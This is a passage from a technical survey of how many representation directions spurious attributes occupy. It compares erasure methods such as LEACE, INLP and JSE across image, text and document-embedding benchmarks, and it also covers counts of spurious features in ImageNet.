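The repair is less complete on real representations, even with more than two environments. A ten-class version of Colored MNIST pairs each digit with its own colour in training and colours the digits at random at test. Treating each of the ten colours as an environment gives up to nine independent differences per digit, so the number of environments does not obviously limit the repair. ISR raised the ERM network's average accuracy from 58.2% to 78.5%, while an oracle reached 99.0%. Average accuracy on the ten worst of the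 100 digit-colour combinations rose from 2.4% to 39.6%. Accuracy on the single worst combination rose from 0% to 21.9%, with a standard deviation of 13 points because each combination has only about 300 images.

Starting from a better network, trained by IRM, helped only somewhat. The ten worst combinations averaged 25.7% before ISR and 45.4% after it. ISR could remove many directions here, so removing too few is not the obvious explanation for the remaining errors. The networks may have learned the digits' shapes poorly because colour predicted the labels so well, or they may have encoded shape and colour in the same directions.

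In two regression experiments on networks, removing directions closed only part of the gap to an oracle. One network predicted how far a picture of clothing had been rotated, with redness as the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues tuned both the number of directions and how strongly to shrink them, but the error in the worst group fell only from 0.291 to 0.270, against 0.164 for an oracle. The other network predicted law students' undergraduate grades, with gender as the spurious attribute, so there was only one direction to remove. The share of variance explained in the worst group rose from 0.163 to 0.193, against 0.299 for an oracle trained on the test data.

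### When removing one direction makes matters worse

The choice of direction can matter far more than the number of directions removed. Holstege and colleagues compared several removal methods on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in which the spurious attribute matched the label between 50% and 90% of the time. They fine-tuned a network on each version, applied each method to the last representation and tested on data without the correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. RLACE learns a projection that prevents a linear classifier from predicting the attribute, and JSE (joint subspace estimation) is Holstege and colleagues' own method.

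| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 50% match in training | 87.3 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| ERM, 90% match in training | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| The same with INLP | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| The same with LEACE | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| The same with RLACE | 57.4 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| The same with JSE | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |

LEACE removes a single direction here, and on Waterbirds this cost 11 points of worst-group accuracy. A short calculation explains why.

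Let u and v again be the bird difference and the background shift. As in the earlier calculation, the direction that LEACE removes mixes the two. If 90% of the birds on each background match it, the mixture is

v + (0.9 − 0.1)u = v + 0.8u

Linear erasure is a map P that sends this vector to zero, so Pv = −0.8Pu. For any linear classifier fitted afterwards, changing the background from land to water therefore moves the score 80% as far as changing a landbird into a waterbird, but in the opposite direction, so water necessarily counts as evidence against a waterbird. When the waterbird is on water and the landbird is on land, the waterbird's score is higher by only 0.2 times the effect of the bird itself. When the backgrounds are swapped, it is higher by 1.8 times that effect.

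The accuracies by group fit this prediction. The ERM network correctly classified 98.4% and 92.0% of the birds in the two groups where bird and background match, and 77.5% and 72.9% in the two groups where they conflict. After LEACE, accuracy was 61.1% and 78.6% in the matching groups, and 91.1% and 95.4% in the conflicting ones. The classifier now does worse on the kinds of image that were most common in training. INLP had a similar effect. In one example from Holstege and colleagues, the classifier after INLP mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, and a map of the image regions behind the prediction highlights the water.

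With a weaker correlation, the factor 0.8 shrinks, and the damage should shrink too. At a 50% match, label and attribute are independent and the factor is zero, so LEACE removes only v. Erasure of this kind is harmless there, with worst-group accuracy of 87.6%, as good as ERM's, but that is also where a classifier needs it least. As the match rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the factor rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and LEACE's worst-group accuracy falls from 86.2% to 81.0%, 73.7% and 61.1%.

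ISR-Mean avoids the problem because it compares birds of the same class, so the difference it finds contains v and no part of u. ISR-Mean and LEACE each remove one direction on Waterbirds, but in separate experiments ISR-Mean gained 13 points over ERM and LEACE lost 11.

### Joint subspace estimation

JSE builds up its perpendicular bird and background subspaces one direction at a time:

1. Fit two logistic regressions at the same time, one for the bird and one for the background, with weight vectors that must be perpendicular.
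2. Test the bird direction. If it passes, project it out of the representation and go back to step 1 with what remains. Continue until a bird direction fails.
3. Test the latest background direction, which the method found after projecting out the bird directions. If it passes, add it to the spurious subspace.
4. Remove the spurious subspace from the original representation, which brings the bird directions back, and start again at step 1. Stop when a background direction fails.

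A background direction passes if it predicts the background better than always guessing the more common background, and better than it predicts the bird. Both tests are t-tests on differences in cross-entropy, with the four groups weighted equally. INLP uses only the first test, so it goes on to remove bird directions that happen to predict the background.

The extra condition protects the core feature, but it also leaves in the representation any direction that is equally useful for predicting the bird and the background. JSE therefore counts only the directions that are *mainly* about the background, and it could return almost none for a network that mixed the two features thoroughly.

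Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on synthetic data in which the spurious subspace has exactly one dimension. Each input has 20 coordinates, one of which determines the main label and another the spurious label. With a correlation of 0.8 between these two coordinates, JSE found a single spurious direction in the run they illustrate. Over 100 runs, its worst-group accuracy averaged 81.4%, compared with 76.0% for ERM and 54.0% for LEACE. LEACE did considerable harm even though it also removed one direction, the correct number for these data.

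INLP's worst-group accuracy on these data was 48.6%, and its results got worse as the sample grew. A larger sample makes it easier to detect that the core coordinate also predicts the spurious label, so INLP becomes more likely to delete that coordinate. More data therefore makes INLP's estimate of dimension less trustworthy here, although it would normally help.

### How complete is the repair?

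Networks trained with a 50% match are a useful ceiling for JSE, because their training data is of the same kind but lacks the correlation. On Waterbirds, JSE reaches that ceiling, and its worst-group accuracy stays between 87.6% and 88.8% at every strength of correlation. On CelebA, it recovers 73% of the accuracy that ERM loses when the match rises from 50% to 90%. On MultiNLI, it recovers 43%, which is less than LEACE recovers.

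The poor result on MultiNLI is surprising at first because the spurious feature is so simple. Holstege and colleagues used two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence as the cue, instead of negation words. The presence or absence of this cue is one bit of information, whereas the backgrounds in Waterbirds vary in many ways. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the cue and the main task overlap in the vector BERT uses to summarize a sentence pair. If so, the obstacle is the angle between the spurious and core directions, and the number of spurious directions is a poor guide to how easily they can be removed. The two-feature example of Ye and colleagues had the same difficulty, because core and spurious information shared a single direction.

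Another experiment on MultiNLI tests whether removal damages the core features. Holstege and colleagues trained BERT only on pairs without the exclamation marks, so it had no reason to use them. They then estimated the spurious directions on data that included the marks and removed them from this network's representation. Removing a feature the network doesn't use should leave its accuracy unchanged, and with JSE it did. With the other methods accuracy fell, and it fell further when the marks were more strongly correlated with the label in the data used for the removal.

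JSE depends on the assumption that the two subspaces are perpendicular, but moderate violations made it perform only slightly worse. When Holstege and colleagues set the angle between the two directions in the synthetic data to 75 degrees, JSE removed a small part of the core direction and left a small part of the spurious one, but it still did better than the other methods. Reducing the representation first was also unnecessary on Waterbirds, where JSE performed about as well on all 2,048 features as on the 300 principal components used in the main experiments.

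### Why a repaired classifier does not reveal the dimension

If removing k directions fully restores worst-group accuracy, the spurious information may still have had fewer than k dimensions. For example, in one variant of JSE, Holstege and colleagues kept the bird subspace and removed everything perpendicular to it, instead of removing the background subspace. On Waterbirds with a 90% match, worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, against 87.8% for ordinary JSE. Accuracy depended on keeping the directions that distinguish the birds, and the others could be removed whether or not they had anything to do with the background.

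The spurious information may also have had more than k dimensions. For a two-class network whose last layer stays fixed, removing one well-chosen direction is always enough, however many spurious directions there are. Let S be the spurious subspace, with r dimensions, and split the last layer's weights into w = s + t, where s lies in S and t is perpendicular to it. Projecting s out of the representation changes the score from w·h to

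w·h − s·h = t·h

Since t is perpendicular to all of S, moving within S no longer changes the score. For example, if w = (1, 1, 1) and the first two coordinates are spurious, projecting out (1, 1, 0) is enough. The score is then the third coordinate alone, even though the representation still contains one of the two dimensions of S, (1, −1, 0).

Refitting the last layer makes the test stricter, because the new classifier can use any spurious information that is left. In the example, it could put weight on (1, −1, 0) if that direction predicts the label in the data used for the fit. Most of the experiments above refit the layer, but Wang and colleagues mention that adapting the original layer also worked well in some cases. A successful repair with a fixed layer shows that the method removed the one combination of spurious features that this layer was using, while success with a refitted layer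 shows that the remaining directions did not hurt the new classifier's performance on the groups in the test.

Those groups involve one labelled attribute per dataset, so a second spurious feature, such as the photographer's watermark in the earlier example, could remain in the representation without lowering the score.

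## How many directions does it take to erase an attribute from a language model?

Estimates for language models range from one direction to several hundred, sometimes for the same attribute. The earliest concern word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. A single principal component explained most of the variance in the ten differences, which would not happen with ten random vectors. But the differences were not parallel, so gender did not occupy exactly one direction.

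Bolukbasi and colleagues called this component the gender direction and removed it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". They noted that the gender subspace could have more dimensions. Ten differences can span at most ten dimensions, and they capture only how explicitly gendered words differ, not how gender is encoded in the rest of the vocabulary.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, excluding inherently gendered words like "mother", and used k-means to sort their vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched male and female bias for 99.9% of the words before the removal and 92.5% afterwards. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". K-means separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so the words were still almost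 linearly separable by their original bias. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words also predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the removal, down from 98.3% before.

A year later, Ravfogel and colleagues used a different embedding for the 35 rounds of INLP described earlier. The table shows how accurately new classifiers could still tell male-biased from female-biased words after those rounds and after smaller removals, including the single projection from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*.

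| What the researchers removed | Amount | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between gendered word pairs | 10 directions | 80.7% | – |
| INLP, stopped early | 10 rounds | 54.4% | – |
| INLP | 35 rounds | 49.3% | 85.0% |
| Difference between the group means | 1 direction | About as low as INLP | 81.6% |

The first row is the most puzzling. The labels came from the difference between "he" and "she", one of the ten pairs whose differences Ravfogel and colleagues removed. Every word then had the same position along the "he"-"she" direction, yet a linear classifier could still recover the label four times out of five.

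### Why removing the defining direction is not enough

Let g be the direction that defines the labels, and let the word vectors x have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. A word counts as female-biased if g·x is positive. If the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the average vector among words with g·x = t is

E[x | g·x = t] = t·Σg / (gᵀΣg)

The two group means therefore differ along Σg, which is a different direction from g unless g is a principal component. Projecting out g leaves everything in the other directions that correlates with the component along g.

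For instance, take two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and label each word by the sign of the first. Deleting the first coordinate removes one direction, but the sign of the second still matches the label 80% of the time. If we instead project out the direction of the difference in means, Σg = (1, 0.8), only 0.8x₁ − x₂ remains. This has no correlation with x₁, and a classifier can do no better than guess the label.

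This explains much of the disagreement over word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed something close to g. The single projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* removes the difference in means. INLP removes neither exactly. Its classifier in this experiment is a support vector machine, whose weights depend mainly on the words near the boundary between the groups, so one round can leave much of the difference in means in place.

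Many of INLP's later rounds probably had little to do with gender. As a side effect, the 35 rounds raised the correlation between the embedding's word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, while the single mean projection left it at 0.373. But following the mean projection with projections along random directions produced the same improvement.

### What nonlinear classifiers still recover

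In the Gaussian example, removing the right direction prevents even a nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute. Real embeddings are not Gaussian, and in the table above a small neural network still recovered gender with more than 80% accuracy after either kind of linear erasure.

A difference in spread is enough to cause this. Suppose that, after erasure, both groups of words average zero along some direction, but one group has a standard deviation of 3 and the other a standard deviation of 1. Position along that direction then ranks the two groups no better than chance, but distance from zero is larger for a random word from the first group than for one from the second 80% of the time. This probability is called the AUC (here 0.80), where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With ten such independent directions, the sum of the squared distances gives an AUC of 0.999.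 Linear erasure would remove nothing, because the means are equal, but erasing the attribute completely by projection would require removing all ten directions.

For some nonlinear methods the question "how many directions?" has no answer at all. The method in *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the attribute and then moves each vector separately. If f(x) is the network's log-odds for the attribute, the method reduces ½f(x)² with the step

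x → x − f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

For a linear f without a constant term, the gradient ∇f is the same weight vector everywhere, and the step is the projection that INLP uses. For a nonlinear f, the gradient varies between inputs, so each input moves in its own direction and the representation keeps its full rank.

How much the leftover information matters depends on the layers that follow. A linear last layer with two classes can't use it to predict the attribute, as noted earlier. But the later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could in principle recover an attribute that was erased in the middle of the model.

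### Erasure when the attribute predicts the label

Gender is not strictly a spurious feature in the word-embedding experiments, because they have no separate label to predict. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on two tasks in which the attribute correlates with a label.

In the first task, a classifier predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the attribute is whether the writer uses African American English or Standard American English. The researchers varied how strongly sentiment and dialect were linked while keeping the total numbers balanced. The "gap" in the table is the difference in the classifier's accuracy between the two dialects, for tweets with a given sentiment.

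| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A classifier will probably lose some accuracy when it can no longer use dialect as a shortcut. But the original classifier reached 76% even with no correlation to exploit, compared with 67% after erasure at the strongest correlation. INLP seems to have removed information about sentiment along with dialect, much as linear erasure removed information about the birds in Waterbirds.

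The second task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography, and gender is the attribute to erase. To erase gender within professions as well as overall, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted the classifier in each round of INLP on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. They used 100 classifiers for word counts, 150 for averaged word vectors and 300 for BERT. These counts are not measured dimensions, and by the earlier bound of K(C − 1), removing 28 directions would be enough to equalize the means for the two genders within all 28 professions.

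The 300 rounds for BERT cut accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2% and roughly halved the typical gender gap, from 0.184 to 0.095. Part of the gap may have remained because equal means don't guarantee equal error rates. Estimation error may also have contributed, since some professions have far fewer biographies of one gender than of the other.

### Document embeddings

More recent models turn a whole document into one vector, and search tools compare these vectors to find texts on the same subject. Attributes such as language can distort the comparison. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of this distortion disappears as the number of directions removed increases, in one of the few experiments to vary that number systematically.

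One of their collections, SwiLTra, contains summaries of 2,784 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, each in German, French and Italian, and the attribute to remove is the language. Another, SCOTUS, contains 7,506 summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Oyez, Wikipedia and LexisNexis, and the attribute is the source. Their main embedding model, E5-small, produces 384-dimensional vectors.

They fitted each removal on half of the documents and tested it on the other half in two ways. They trained new classifiers to identify the language or source, and they checked how often a document's counterpart (such as the same decision in another language) was among its ten nearest neighbours. Most of the removals use principal components and need no labels. The last row of the table uses LEACE, fitted with the true language or source labels.

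| Directions removed | SwiLTra, linear AUC | SwiLTra, nonlinear AUC | SwiLTra, counterpart found | SCOTUS, linear AUC | SCOTUS, nonlinear AUC | SCOTUS, counterpart found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 49% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 63% |
| First principal component | 0.906 | 0.997 | 90% | 0.882 | 0.979 | 72% |
| First two components | 0.634 | – | 97% | – | – | – |
| First 22 or 23 components | 0.600 | 0.817 | 88% | 0.677 | 0.756 | 77% |
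| Two directions, LEACE | 0.577 | 0.923 | 97% | 0.615 | 0.880 | 80% |

On SwiLTra, removing the second component as well lowers the linear AUC from 0.906 to 0.634, close to the 0.577 that LEACE reaches with labels. (LEACE doesn't reach 0.5 because it equalizes the means of the documents it was fitted on, and the means of new documents differ slightly.) Three languages have three means, which can differ in at most two directions, so this result doesn't show that the model stores language in two dimensions. With only the German and French texts, removing one component lowers the AUC from 0.999 to 0.632.

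In E5-small, the average German, French and Italian documents differ along two directions, and the first two principal components contain 99% of the space these directions span. Someone with no language labels could therefore find and remove this space by looking only at the variance.

This works less well on SCOTUS, where the first two components contain 87% of the corresponding space. Removing 22 components leaves a higher linear AUC than removing two directions found using labels, and a substantial gap remains with up to 64 components removed. This is probably because some of the difference between sources lies in directions of small variance, which principal component analysis reaches last but a linear classifier can still use.

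The choice of embedding model matters even more. In a second model, MiniLM, the first two components contain only 27% of the space in which the SCOTUS sources differ, and removing the first leaves the linear AUC unchanged at 0.986. LEACE still lowers it to 0.611 by removing two directions. Both models therefore need the same number of directions removed, but a method without labels can find them easily only in E5-small.

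Guessing the number of groups correctly doesn't solve this problem. Kiepura and colleagues also clustered the documents and used the clusters in place of the true labels. For SwiLTra, this gave the same result as the true labels, 0.577. For SCOTUS with only two of the sources, the method produced two clusters, the correct number, in both models. In E5-small the clusters largely matched the sources, with an agreement score of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In MiniLM the score was close to zero, so the clusters must have followed some other property of the documents.

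Removing more directions than necessary makes search results worse. With two components removed from the SwiLTra embeddings, the search finds 97% of the counterparts, and with 22 or 23 removed it finds 88%. Removals of this size, fitted on one collection, also lowered a standard ranking score between 0 and 1 by 0.006 to 0.017 on five unrelated legal search tasks. This drop is small but consistent with a loss of useful information.

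The methods rank differently on the nonlinear test. After LEACE, a small neural network still identifies the language with an AUC of 0.923, while removing 22 or 23 components, a much broader change, lowers this to 0.817. Some nonlinear information about language therefore lies outside the two directions in which the means differ, and some remains even after the broader removal. Despite this remaining information, the search found 97% of the counterparts after LEACE. Removing just one component had already raised the share from 49% to 90%, although a linear classifier could still identify the language fairly well.

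Language is unusually easy to remove in SwiLTra because every decision appears in all three languages, which makes language independent of the content. This resembles the version of Waterbirds with a 50% match, where linear erasure also did no harm. Kiepura and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study how a correlation between the attribute and the content would affect erasure. Their results are evidence about the geometry of language and source, but not about a spurious correlation with a label.

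### Counts in sparse-autoencoder features

Ideally, each concept would have its own feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions, so removing a concept would mean deleting one entry. To test this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and fed them to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

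A linear probe, which reads a single direction, could identify each value of each concept. A classifier limited to a few autoencoder features generally needed about ten before its accuracy stopped improving. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. One direction and ten features can describe the same information, just as one direction and a hundred neurons did in the earlier example.

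The features were also less specific than they looked. When Mueller and colleagues changed the top feature for one concept at a time, other concepts often changed too. Deleting all ten features for a spurious attribute might therefore affect other properties, even if each feature seemed specific to that attribute.

Kiepura and colleagues ran a sharper test on documents, keeping the number of directions fixed at 32 while changing how they chose and removed them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings and selected the 32 features most closely associated with the document clusters. They then compared deleting these features' directions with removing everything that correlates linearly with the features.

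| What they removed | Directions | SwiLTra, linear AUC | SCOTUS, linear AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directions of 32 selected features | 32 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Everything correlated with the 32 selected features | 32 | 0.616 | 0.727 |
| Everything correlated with 32 features chosen at random | 32 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Everything correlated with 32 random directions | 32 | 0.819 | 0.887 |
| The differences between the true group means | 2 | 0.577 | 0.615 |

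Deleting 32 selected directions achieves almost nothing, for the same reason as with the word embeddings. If the rows of a matrix D are the feature directions, the first method projects out the span of Dᵀ and the second projects out the span of ΣDᵀ, just as one can project out g or Σg. Both spans have 32 dimensions, but removing the first leaves the language fully readable, while removing the second nearly erases it.

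Random features work almost as well as the selected ones, and even random directions unrelated to the autoencoder remove a good part of the attribute. This is probably because multiplying a vector by Σ stretches it towards the directions of largest variance, which in E5-small carry much of the information about language and source. So 32 can't be the number of features that encode the attribute.

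Kiepura and colleagues mention a method called SHIFT, which removes spurious signals from a classifier by deleting features that a person has chosen. How many features the person has to delete will depend partly on how finely the dictionary divides the attribute, so the number is hard to compare with a count of directions.

Deleting features completely may also be too crude. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, took the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of these neurons were common to all four in the language model itself, compared with about 18% in a sparse autoencoder with some 16,000 features. Deleting everything that responds strongly to nouns would thus damage the representation of verbs, though less so in the autoencoder. (The number 80 was the researchers'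 choice and not a measurement.)

They then compared deletion with a gentler method, which weakens an activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept. They scored each method by how much more it harmed the target concept than the others. The gentler method scored higher on autoencoder features than on the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, and deletion did in only 19 of 40. A neuron or feature can carry the target concept at some activation levels and other concepts at others, which a count of deleted units does not reflect.

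All of these counts also depend on the data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case where an autoencoder feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, failed to generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text. They also describe a hypothetical case closer to the present problem, in which someone trains an autoencoder on texts where gender and profession are strongly correlated, finds a feature that links the two, and intervenes on it to reduce the bias. In texts without that correlation, the same feature may have a different function, and the right set of features to remove may also differ.

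## How many spurious features do realistic data contain?

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI can't be used to count the spurious features in realistic data, because each records only one spurious attribute. Waterbirds has a label for the background but none for lighting, camera angle or sharpness. A method that looks for directions associated with the labels will therefore find few, however many spurious features the photographs contain. CivilComments is an exception, since it records eight identities.

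*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) calls the assumption that training data contain a single spurious feature "tenuous". It contrasts Waterbirds with the volleyball class of ImageNet, where both the background and a co-occurring object predict the label. The review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known spurious features, and that removing these can lead the model to exploit unknown ones.

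Zhou and colleagues call Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds low-dimensional, in contrast to the "high-dimensional and subtle shifts" of benchmarks like DomainBed. This is their interpretation, as they did not measure the dimension. In trained networks, they measured how much each coordinate's correlation with the label varies between environments, and they reported the median over all coordinates. On Waterbirds, the median was 0.22 when the environments shared a strong bias and 0.42 when they did not.

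That median is a poor measure of the number of spurious directions. A single spurious direction that involves every neuron can make it large. If 1,000 of 2,048 coordinates varied independently, the median would still be zero, because more than half of the coordinates would be stable.

### Searching ImageNet for unlabelled spurious features

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and no labels for spurious features, so researchers have to look for them in trained classifiers. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for features they call harmful, which are enough for the classifier to predict the class even when the object is absent. For example, several networks classify a picture of a bird feeder with no bird as a hummingbird.

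Their procedure for each class has four steps:

1. Take a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, and multiply each of its 2,048 last-layer features by its weight for the class. Apart from a constant, these products add up to the class score.
2. Run principal component analysis on the products, using the training images of the class. Each component contributes its own amount to the score.
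3. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, start from a grey image and change it to increase the component's contribution. Keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence.
4. Show a person the generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and maps of the relevant image regions. The person marks the component as spurious if these consistently show something other than the object.

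The first labeller took about 13 hours to go through all 1,000 classes and found 337 spurious components. After a second labeller checked these, 322 remained, in 233 classes.

An earlier survey by Singla and Feizi counted neurons instead. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, it covered the five neurons with the largest average contribution to each class score, and five people voted on whether each neuron responded mainly to something other than the object. This yielded 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The counts differ partly because these features did not have to be harmful.

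The two surveys also count different things. For the class "groom", four of the five neurons responded to nearly the same images, and the voters marked three of them as spurious and one as core. Principal components of the same network separated the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees. The total of 630 therefore counts some features more than once and omits others, including the bird feeder.

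Singla and Feizi had reported no spurious feature in 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later chose for a test set. If they found the same share of all affected classes as they did of these, 54%, their 357 classes would imply about 660 in total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete surveys. The estimate is a rough guess, because the 100 classes are not a random sample and the two surveys used different networks and criteria, but neither list looks close to complete.

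### Do other networks use the same features?

The test set, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 photographs for each of the 100 classes, all showing the spurious feature without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues measure how reliably a classifier gives pictures of the object a higher class probability than these photographs, and report the result as an AUC averaged over the classes. A classifier that recognizes the object should score close to 1.

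The network used for the search scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network trained on ImageNet alone, scored 0.803, and a version pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k scored 0.910. Some of these spurious features, such as flags, are separate classes in ImageNet-21k, which may help a network distinguish them from the object.

These scores don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because each photograph had misled at least two of four classifiers before it entered the test set. A classifier can also have a high AUC and still make many errors. The pretrained ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as quills.

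Neuhaus and colleagues then removed the positive contributions of all known spurious components from the class scores. The original network's average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The remaining errors probably come partly from components that the labellers did not mark. One named feature can also involve several components. For hummingbirds, one component corresponds to images of the feeder and another to images showing only part of it.

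### Why a total over classes is not a rank

The 322 components come from 233 separate analyses, so they need not be 322 different directions in the representation. Let w_k be the last layer's weights for class k and let v be one of the class's components. Its contribution to the score is a constant times

(w_k ⊙ v)·(h(x) − average h for class k)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each component therefore reads one direction of the representation, w_k ⊙ v. The rank of the 322 directions could be far below 322 if many classes share them. Twigs, for instance, are a spurious feature for several birds. If twenty classes read twigs from the same direction, they add twenty to the total but only one to the rank.

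The rank of all spurious information could also be higher than 322, because the labellers saw only ten components per class. The sum over classes is therefore an upper limit only on the rank of the directions they found.

The number of spurious features per class is more relevant to a two-class task, and it is small. Among affected classes, Neuhaus and colleagues found an average of 1.4 spurious components per class, and Singla and Feizi found an average of 1.8 spurious neurons. This somewhat supports the view that a typical task involves few strong spurious features. But a search for features that can trigger a class on their own will miss weaker ones that do so only in combination.

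### Several spurious features at once

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues introduced UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the background and a co-occurring object both predict the label, and ImageNet-W, a version of ImageNet with an added watermark. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet to 49.4% on ImageNet-W. Across many architectures and training methods, reducing reliance on one spurious feature increased reliance on others.

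*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tests DFR and other methods on UrbanCars and on a harder dataset of cats and dogs with four artificial spurious features: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each feature matches the label 95% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. JTT gives extra weight to training examples that a first network misclassified. PEEL, Alavi's method, looks for edits that change the classifier's score without changing the object, then retrains the network on edited images.

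| Method | UrbanCars (two spurious features) | Cats and dogs (four spurious features) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 0.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 34.4 |
| DFR | 86.9 | 43.6 |
| PEEL | 94.1 | 71.3 |

Last-layer retraining works well with two known spurious features on UrbanCars. The low DFR score for cats and dogs doesn't show that four spurious features are too many, because that network started from random weights and seems not to have learned to recognize the animals, while the UrbanCars network started from ImageNet weights. Retraining only the last layer of the cats-and-dogs network on edited images gave 19.0%. The same procedure reached 95.7% on a pretrained network with two spurious features.

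More features do make balanced data harder to find. If two features each match the label 95% of the time, independently, both conflict with it in one image out of 400. With four such features, all four conflict with it in one image out of 160,000. Alavi's training set had 8,000 images, so its hardest groups were practically empty.

### Does fixing one feature increase reliance on another?

JTT produced the Whac-A-Mole effect on UrbanCars. It closed the accuracy gap for conflicting backgrounds but left accuracy 16.4 points lower when the object conflicted with the label. Alavi explains such results with a linear model in which the core feature and the spurious features each match the label with their own probability ρ, independently given the label. Logistic regression then gives each feature a vote of strength

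log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

for the label it suggests. Training on edited images that randomize a feature removes its vote and leaves the others unchanged.

For example, suppose the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, the background 96% and the object 80%. Their votes are 2.20, 3.18 and 1.39. If only the background conflicts with the label, the total for the correct label is 2.20 + 1.39 − 3.18 = 0.41, so the classifier is right. Once training has randomized the object, the total is 2.20 − 3.18 = −0.98, and the classifier is wrong.

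The background gap has widened because these images have lost the object's vote, which happened to favor the right label. The weight on the background hasn't changed, so a wider gap is not enough to show that a network relies more on the other feature. The worst group, in which both features conflict with the label, improves from −2.37 to −0.98, and in this model removing a vote never lowers worst-group accuracy. Randomizing the background instead would have fixed every group, because the core's vote would then exceed the object's by 0.81.

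Many weak features can do as much harm as a few strong ones. A feature that matches the label only 60% of the time has a vote of 0.41. When ten such features all conflict with the label, their combined vote is larger than the core feature's, although no single one's is. Training would have to randomize at least five of the ten to protect every group.

Alavi tested the rule on photographs by adding a watermark to Waterbirds-style images. The watermark matched the bird 90% of the time and the background 95%. Randomizing the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the bird. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicted. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomized, to 85.8% with the watermark randomized, and to 98.2% with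 both randomized.

When eight artificial features were added to images of cats and dogs, randomizing the first four during training did not protect the classifier against the other four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups where the only conflicting features were among those other four, so a classifier can evidently stop using four spurious features and still rely on four more.

The same experiment shows how a search can undercount spurious features. One natural test changes a single feature and checks whether the prediction changes. In three of five runs this test found none, because the other seven features kept the prediction the same. A test that measured how much the score changed found all eight.

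Alavi drew these features onto the images independently of one another, so the experiments show how a classifier behaves with several spurious features, not how many a natural dataset contains. Spurious features in natural data may overlap. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing transformers' reliance on several spurious features, speculates that a single word or image patch can carry information from more than one of them. Alavi also measured the features' effects on the score, so the eight features need not correspond to eight directions in the representation.

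### Invariant risk minimization on text

IRM has succeeded with two environments on several kinds of text, but with one spurious feature at a time. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used book reviews, news articles and film descriptions in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They froze the language model DistilBERT and trained a linear layer on its 768-dimensional representation, with either ERM or IRM.

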